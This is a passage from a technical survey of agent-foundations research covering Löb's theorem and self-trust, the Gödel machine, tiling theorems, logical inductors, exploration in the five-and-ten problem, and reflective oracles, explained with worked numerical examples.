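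- **Added:** Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ, so an agent that believes φ never believes that it fails to know φ. A weaker system has Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ instead.

Such an agent can believe φ without believing that it believes φ. It knows that whatever it knows is true. It can also believe "if I believe φ, then φ is true" without believing φ, which Löb's theorem would rule out. But it need not regard all its beliefs as knowledge. The axiom Bφ → BKφ would require this, but it would also bring back positive introspection, since knowledge implies belief.

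The knowledge half of both systems still leads to a contradiction if self-referential sentences are allowed, and Ahrenbach insists that a reflective agent must be able to consider them. Take a sentence ψ equivalent to ¬Kψ. If the agent knew ψ, then ψ would be true and the agent wouldn't know it. So ¬Kψ is a theorem, and therefore so is ψ. But the agent knows every theorem, so it knows ψ, which is a contradiction. Dropping introspection doesn't help, because the argument doesn't use it. The belief half avoids this contradiction because it has no axiom Bφ → φ.

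Even so, the belief half doesn't overcome the obstacle, because it allows A to believe that B's conclusions are true but gives A no reason to. Also, an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA can't give up positive introspection, because PA proves □S → □□S.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself. It contains axioms that describe its hardware, software, environment and utility function. While it works on its task, it also searches for a proof that switching to a new program now would bring higher expected utility than continuing with the current one. When it finds such a proof, it switches. If the axioms are sound, every switch is an improvement by that standard.

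The machine can make a single switch without proving that its theory is sound, because it already has the proof it acts on. The obstacle appears when it evaluates a program that will go on rewriting itself. The results of both the old and new programs then include those of future rewrites, which the machine hasn't found yet. If both programs would make the same rewrites, those results may cancel out, much as they do in Dai's comparison. A faster proof searcher is harder to justify. To count finding improvements sooner as an advantage, the machine has to infer that a rewrite is good from the fact that the new program will have proved it good. The machine may therefore reject improvements to its own proof searcher.

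Recent systems inspired by this design rely on estimates instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code, producing a branching tree of versions. Earlier systems of this type gave priority to developing the versions that scored highest on programming tests. Wang and colleagues find that a version's score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so they judge each version together with its descendants, a group called its clade. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to such estimates, but they do not guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement.

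### Trust in a later choice

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that follow UDT and maximize expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

Their simplest theorem covers agents that choose a whole policy at once. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that looks the same from outside, in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then chooses the actions the modification would have forced. If the world responds only to outward behaviour, both policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles every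 action and leaves no later decision to trust. They want to respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

Their main theorem is about Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses a response to one observation at a time. Suppose a self-modification would force the agent to take some action later. In outline, the proof is:

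1. The modification is worth as much as pretending to make it and then taking the forced action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best available pair of an ordinary action now and an action later.
3. That pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the later action will be whichever one maximizes expected utility.
4. The agent knows that it will choose the later action by maximizing expected utility, so this condition adds nothing new. The modification is therefore no better than some ordinary action.

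Each modification may change the response to only one observation. The proof also has to exclude coordination problems. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button. It knows which try it is on, but on the second try it can't remember its first choice. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and it might do better to rewrite itself.

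Line 3 plays the role that □S → S would have played for a proof-based agent. Demski and colleagues call the assumption behind it "Faith in Joint Argmax" and admit that it is strong. The agent must value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this confidence, but the proof assumes it without showing how an agent could acquire it.

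A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. The error does not grow in the proof, so no self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. For the agent to come to trust itself fully, ε must shrink towards zero for all available self-modifications at once as the agent learns.

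## From proofs to probabilities: expected utility under logical uncertainty

An agent that maximizes expected utility has to weigh consequences that it can neither prove nor refute. Proofs are still enough if the only uncertainty is about chance events with known odds. Suppose a world tosses a fair coin. Action 1 yields a utility of 12 on heads and 0 on tails, and action 2 yields 5 either way. The programmer can write the world to run both cases and return the average utility, V. PA then proves A=1 → V=6 and A=2 → V=5, and the agent takes action 1. If the exact average is hard to calculate, the agent can compare provable lower bounds on V instead, as some of the earlier designs did with U.

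This stops working when a hard calculation replaces the coin. Suppose action 1 yields 12 unless the trillionth digit of π is a 7, in which case it yields 0. PA can prove what the digit is, but the shortest proof may be much longer than the agent's search limit. Within that limit, the best lower bound the agent can prove for action 1 may be V≥0, so it takes action 2, which yields 5. Most people would take action 1, since nine digits out of ten are not a 7. An agent that relies on provable lower bounds acts as if every question it can't settle has the worst possible answer.

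### Uncertainty about what follows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, contrast it with ordinary uncertainty using a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because we didn't see the coin toss that determined the input, and thinking harder won't help. Or we may know the input but not have worked out the output, for instance because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π. This second case is logical uncertainty, and thinking harder does help with it.

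Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the logical consequences of what one already knows. If S implies T, then T must be at least as probable as S. Every true statement about a digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit. A theory of logical uncertainty therefore has to relax this rule for implications that the reasoner has not yet proved.

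Suppose we have such probabilities, written P. The expected utility of action a is then

E(U | A=a) = the sum, over all utilities u, of u × P(A=a and U=u) / P(A=a)

If the agent assigns probability 0.1 to a 7 whichever action it takes, action 1 has expected utility 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Consequence statements are a special case. If the agent is certain that A=a → U=u, it assigns the same probability to "A=a and U=u" as to A=a alone, so the formula gives u.

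The formula is undefined when the agent is certain that it won't take action a, because it then requires dividing 0 by 0. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian that knows its own source code always has this problem, since it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including the truth about which action it will take.

An agent that is almost certain isn't much better off. In the five-and-ten problem, it might assign a probability of 0.999 to "A=5 and U=5" and 0.001 to "A=10 and U=0". The formula then values the five at 5 and the ten at 0, so the agent takes the five and sees nothing that contradicts its probabilities. These probabilities mislead the agent in the same way a spurious proof does.

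A probabilistic chicken rule makes the agent take any action whose probability falls below some small ε. This keeps the denominator in the action's conditional expected utility, which is the action's probability, away from zero. It also makes the agent try every action occasionally and learn its consequences.

### What exploration teaches

Suppose an agent plays the five-and-ten problem 10,000 times and, through random exploration, takes each bill in at least 1 per cent of the rounds. It starts convinced that the ten is worth nothing. Exploration alone would lead it to take the ten about 100 times over the run, and each ten pays 10, so its estimate soon rises. From then on it takes the ten 99 per cent of the time and earns an average of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 per round.

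The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, Demski and Garrabrant note, it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

But a predictor may be able to tell when the agent is about to explore. Suppose it then swaps the ten for a worthless piece of paper. The same agent now sees about 100 tens, all worth nothing, and goes on taking the five, for an average of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95. Its estimate is correct as a conditional expectation, because every ten it takes is worth nothing. A ten taken deliberately would have been worth 10, but the agent never takes one that way. The troll that blows up the bridge under exploratory crossings exploits the same difference between exploratory and deliberate actions.

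Exploration can also make a bad action look good. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who doesn't steal. The interviewer may fail to predict an occasional random theft, or may forgive it as a one-off, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

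### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues obtain the probabilities from an imaginary stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day n is the sentence's probability on that day. Meanwhile, a slow process outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

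A trader is a program that produces a strategy for buying and selling each day, based on the prices so far. Each day, we calculate what its holdings would be worth under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem is published, the trader could lose everything it has spent. From then on, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, having risked only a finite sum.

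A market is a **logical inductor** if no trader whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time exploits it. *Logical Induction* proves that a computable market of this kind exists for any such process of publishing theorems. In outline, the construction combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this trader can gain almost nothing.

Many properties follow from the single criterion. Prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a program can quickly write down a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof won't appear until much later. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

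For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's price for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. The price of "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA proves neither that sentence nor its negation.

### Prices about prices

PA can describe the market's own program, so the market includes shares in statements about its own prices. If n is large and the price of a sentence on day n lies clearly between two bounds, then the price that day of "this price lies between these bounds" is close to 1. This holds for any sequence of sentences that a program can write down quickly, with a margin of error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

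This holds even for liar sentences. For each n, let X be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Its shares are too cheap if the price is below 80 cents, because X is then true, and too expensive otherwise, because X is then false. The paper requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents. The price converges to 80 cents and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on.

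Logical inductors also learn to trust their future prices more than their present ones, which is a probabilistic form of the trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for proof-based agents. All these guarantees concern the long run, so a market would still meet the criterion if someone ruined every price on the 23rd day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and it isn't a decision procedure.

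This definition of conditional probability sets P(S | T) to 1 whenever P(T) is 0, since a contradiction implies everything. With utility scaled from 0 to 1, expected utility is the average of the probabilities that utility exceeds 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on. If an action has a probability of exactly 0, all of these probabilities conditional on the action are 1, so the action seems to have the highest possible utility. This is the implicit chicken rule of modal UDT, but it no longer applies if the action has a probability of even one in a billion.

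### Two obstacles for agents that use the market

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, first considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It takes the five if the market's conditional expected utility is higher for the five, and the ten otherwise.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition turns out false. Its bets about the five are accurate, but its bets about the ten push the expected utility of taking the ten down to about 0. The agent therefore takes the five, which cancels the false bets about the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The market can't correct beliefs about actions the agent never takes, so there is a logical inductor with which the agent ends up taking the five every time.

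A commenter suggested funding other traders before each decision, so that the market gives every action a probability of at least ε. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dominant trader wouldn't lose any money from this, because it loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten, and the market giving that action some probability isn't enough.

Exploration does solve this version, and the agent then takes the ten except in a small share of cases. Garrabrant's next example defeats exploration. On top of the bill, the agent receives 100 times the probability that the market assigned to its taking the five. With exploration at 1 per cent, the payoffs are these:

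| What the agent usually does | Payoff when it takes the five | Payoff when it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 104 | 109 |
| Takes the ten | 6 | 11 |

The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so it assigns the same probability whichever bill the agent takes that day. Whatever that probability is, taking the ten pays 5 more. The agent learns this, takes the ten nearly always and gets 11, though it would have got about 104 if it had made a habit of taking the five. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is exactly as well informed as the agent. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect against a similarly powerful opponent that tries to imitate it.

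Slepnev replied that agents in provability logic, or with a halting oracle, don't need the chicken rule. He concluded that the first obstacle, at least, comes from the approximation rather than from what it approximates. He is right for the plain five-and-ten problem, and Eisenstat described how to apply the idea to a market that gives proven statements a probability of 1 and respects propositional logic every day. Once A=10 → U=10 is proven, "A=10 and U=10" has the same probability as "A=10", so the expected utility of taking the ten is 10, however unlikely the agent is to take it.

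Eisenstat added that the market was meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove such conditionals, and he thought those problems would need new ideas. Slepnev's reply is even weaker against the second example, where the payoff depends on the market's prediction about the agent. Modal UDT also fails when a predictor rewards only what it can prove.

### Choosing as if one knew less

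The second obstacle arises when the agent knows something that a much more powerful predictor doesn't, in this case a random bit, 0 or 1, drawn each day. If the bit is 0, the agent gets only the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, the agent gets the bill it takes plus 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the five had the bit been 0.

The best policy is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1. Ignoring exploration, this earns 5 half the time and 110 half the time, for an average of 57.5. But an agent that knows the bit is 0 sees nothing to gain from taking the five, and one that knows it is 1 can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. So it always takes the ten and earns 10. Before learning the bit, it would want to commit to the better policy. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player has to act in a way that doesn't reveal their cards.

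A Bayesian agent could follow UDT and choose its policy using its prior, the probabilities it had before learning the bit. A logical inductor has no such prior, because on an early day it assigns sensible probabilities to only a limited set of sentences. The agent may later need an early probability for a sentence that nobody had considered at the time.

A LessWrong contributor has since designed a market whose early state can be used to answer later questions. Traders may normally consult any price when setting any other, so pricing one new sentence requires pricing them all. In the new design, a trader betting on a sentence of length n may consult only the prices of sentences of length n or less, and it has a separate budget for each length. Any single price can then be found with a finite calculation.

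The market can spend time on a question in proportion to the question's length, and this gives sensible results when a predictor bets on mathematics. Suppose the predictor tells you that the trillionth digit of π is even and asks you for 10 dollars. It says it would have paid you 100 dollars if the digit had been odd, but only if you would pay when the digit was even. The question takes seconds to state, which is too little time to compute the digit, so the early market still gives odd and even equal chances and you pay. If the bet is instead about whether 206,892,346 is even, the early market can work that out, and you keep your money.

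The design shows that a computable market can have early prices for sentences of any length, but not that an agent that defers to those prices chooses well. The contributor's argument that such an agent would adopt good policies relied on correcting early prices by looking at later, more complicated ones, which the new rule forbids. Prices for extremely long sentences may also be worthless.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

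Another line of work is about how agents with unlimited computing power could predict each other at all. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each correctly predicts the other, no pair of choices is stable.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a number p. The oracle answers yes if M returns 1 with probability above p, and no if below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

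Suppose M asks the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and then does the opposite of the answer, returning 0 on a yes and 1 on a no. If the oracle always answered yes, M would always return 0, so the answer should have been no. Always answering no would be wrong for a similar reason. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs.

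An agent can then choose between two actions by asking the oracle one question. The actions have utilities u(0) and u(1), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2 and asks whether that probability is above one half. If u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0.75, the probability is 0.375, so the answer is no and the agent takes action 0. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

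These agents follow causal decision theory, so they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if they calculate expected utility by conditioning on the action. Suppose the predictor asks the oracle the same question the agent does, and let x be the probability that the answer is "both boxes". Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so the agent's action gives no further information about the prediction. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × (1−x), and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever x is. The only consistent value is therefore x=1. The probability of taking one box is then 0, so the expected utility conditional on taking one box is again undefined.

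One could instead replace the oracle's answer to the agent's query everywhere, including where the predictor makes the same query. The agent then takes one box. But the altered oracle may no longer describe other programs correctly. If the predictor instead queries the oracle about a program that runs the agent, the answer it receives doesn't change and the agent takes both boxes. Adjusting the rest of the oracle to match isn't always possible, because no reflective oracle can answer no about a program that always returns 1.

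### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective oracles have been more successful as a foundation for learning. A Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents only if its prior gives some probability to the strategies they use, and those opponents may be Bayesian players with similar priors. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solve it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) with the class of strategies that programs can compute using a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class.

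In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with such beliefs provably converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game either, the result holds for players that use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. An ordinary program can approximate all these strategies with guesses that converge on the right answer, but it can't tell how close a guess is.

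Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning it and has consistent beliefs about its own policy. The players in these results rely on a common oracle, which selects one consistent set of beliefs for all of them. Convergence to equilibrium doesn't produce the cooperation that proof-based agents achieve with their copies, because the equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.
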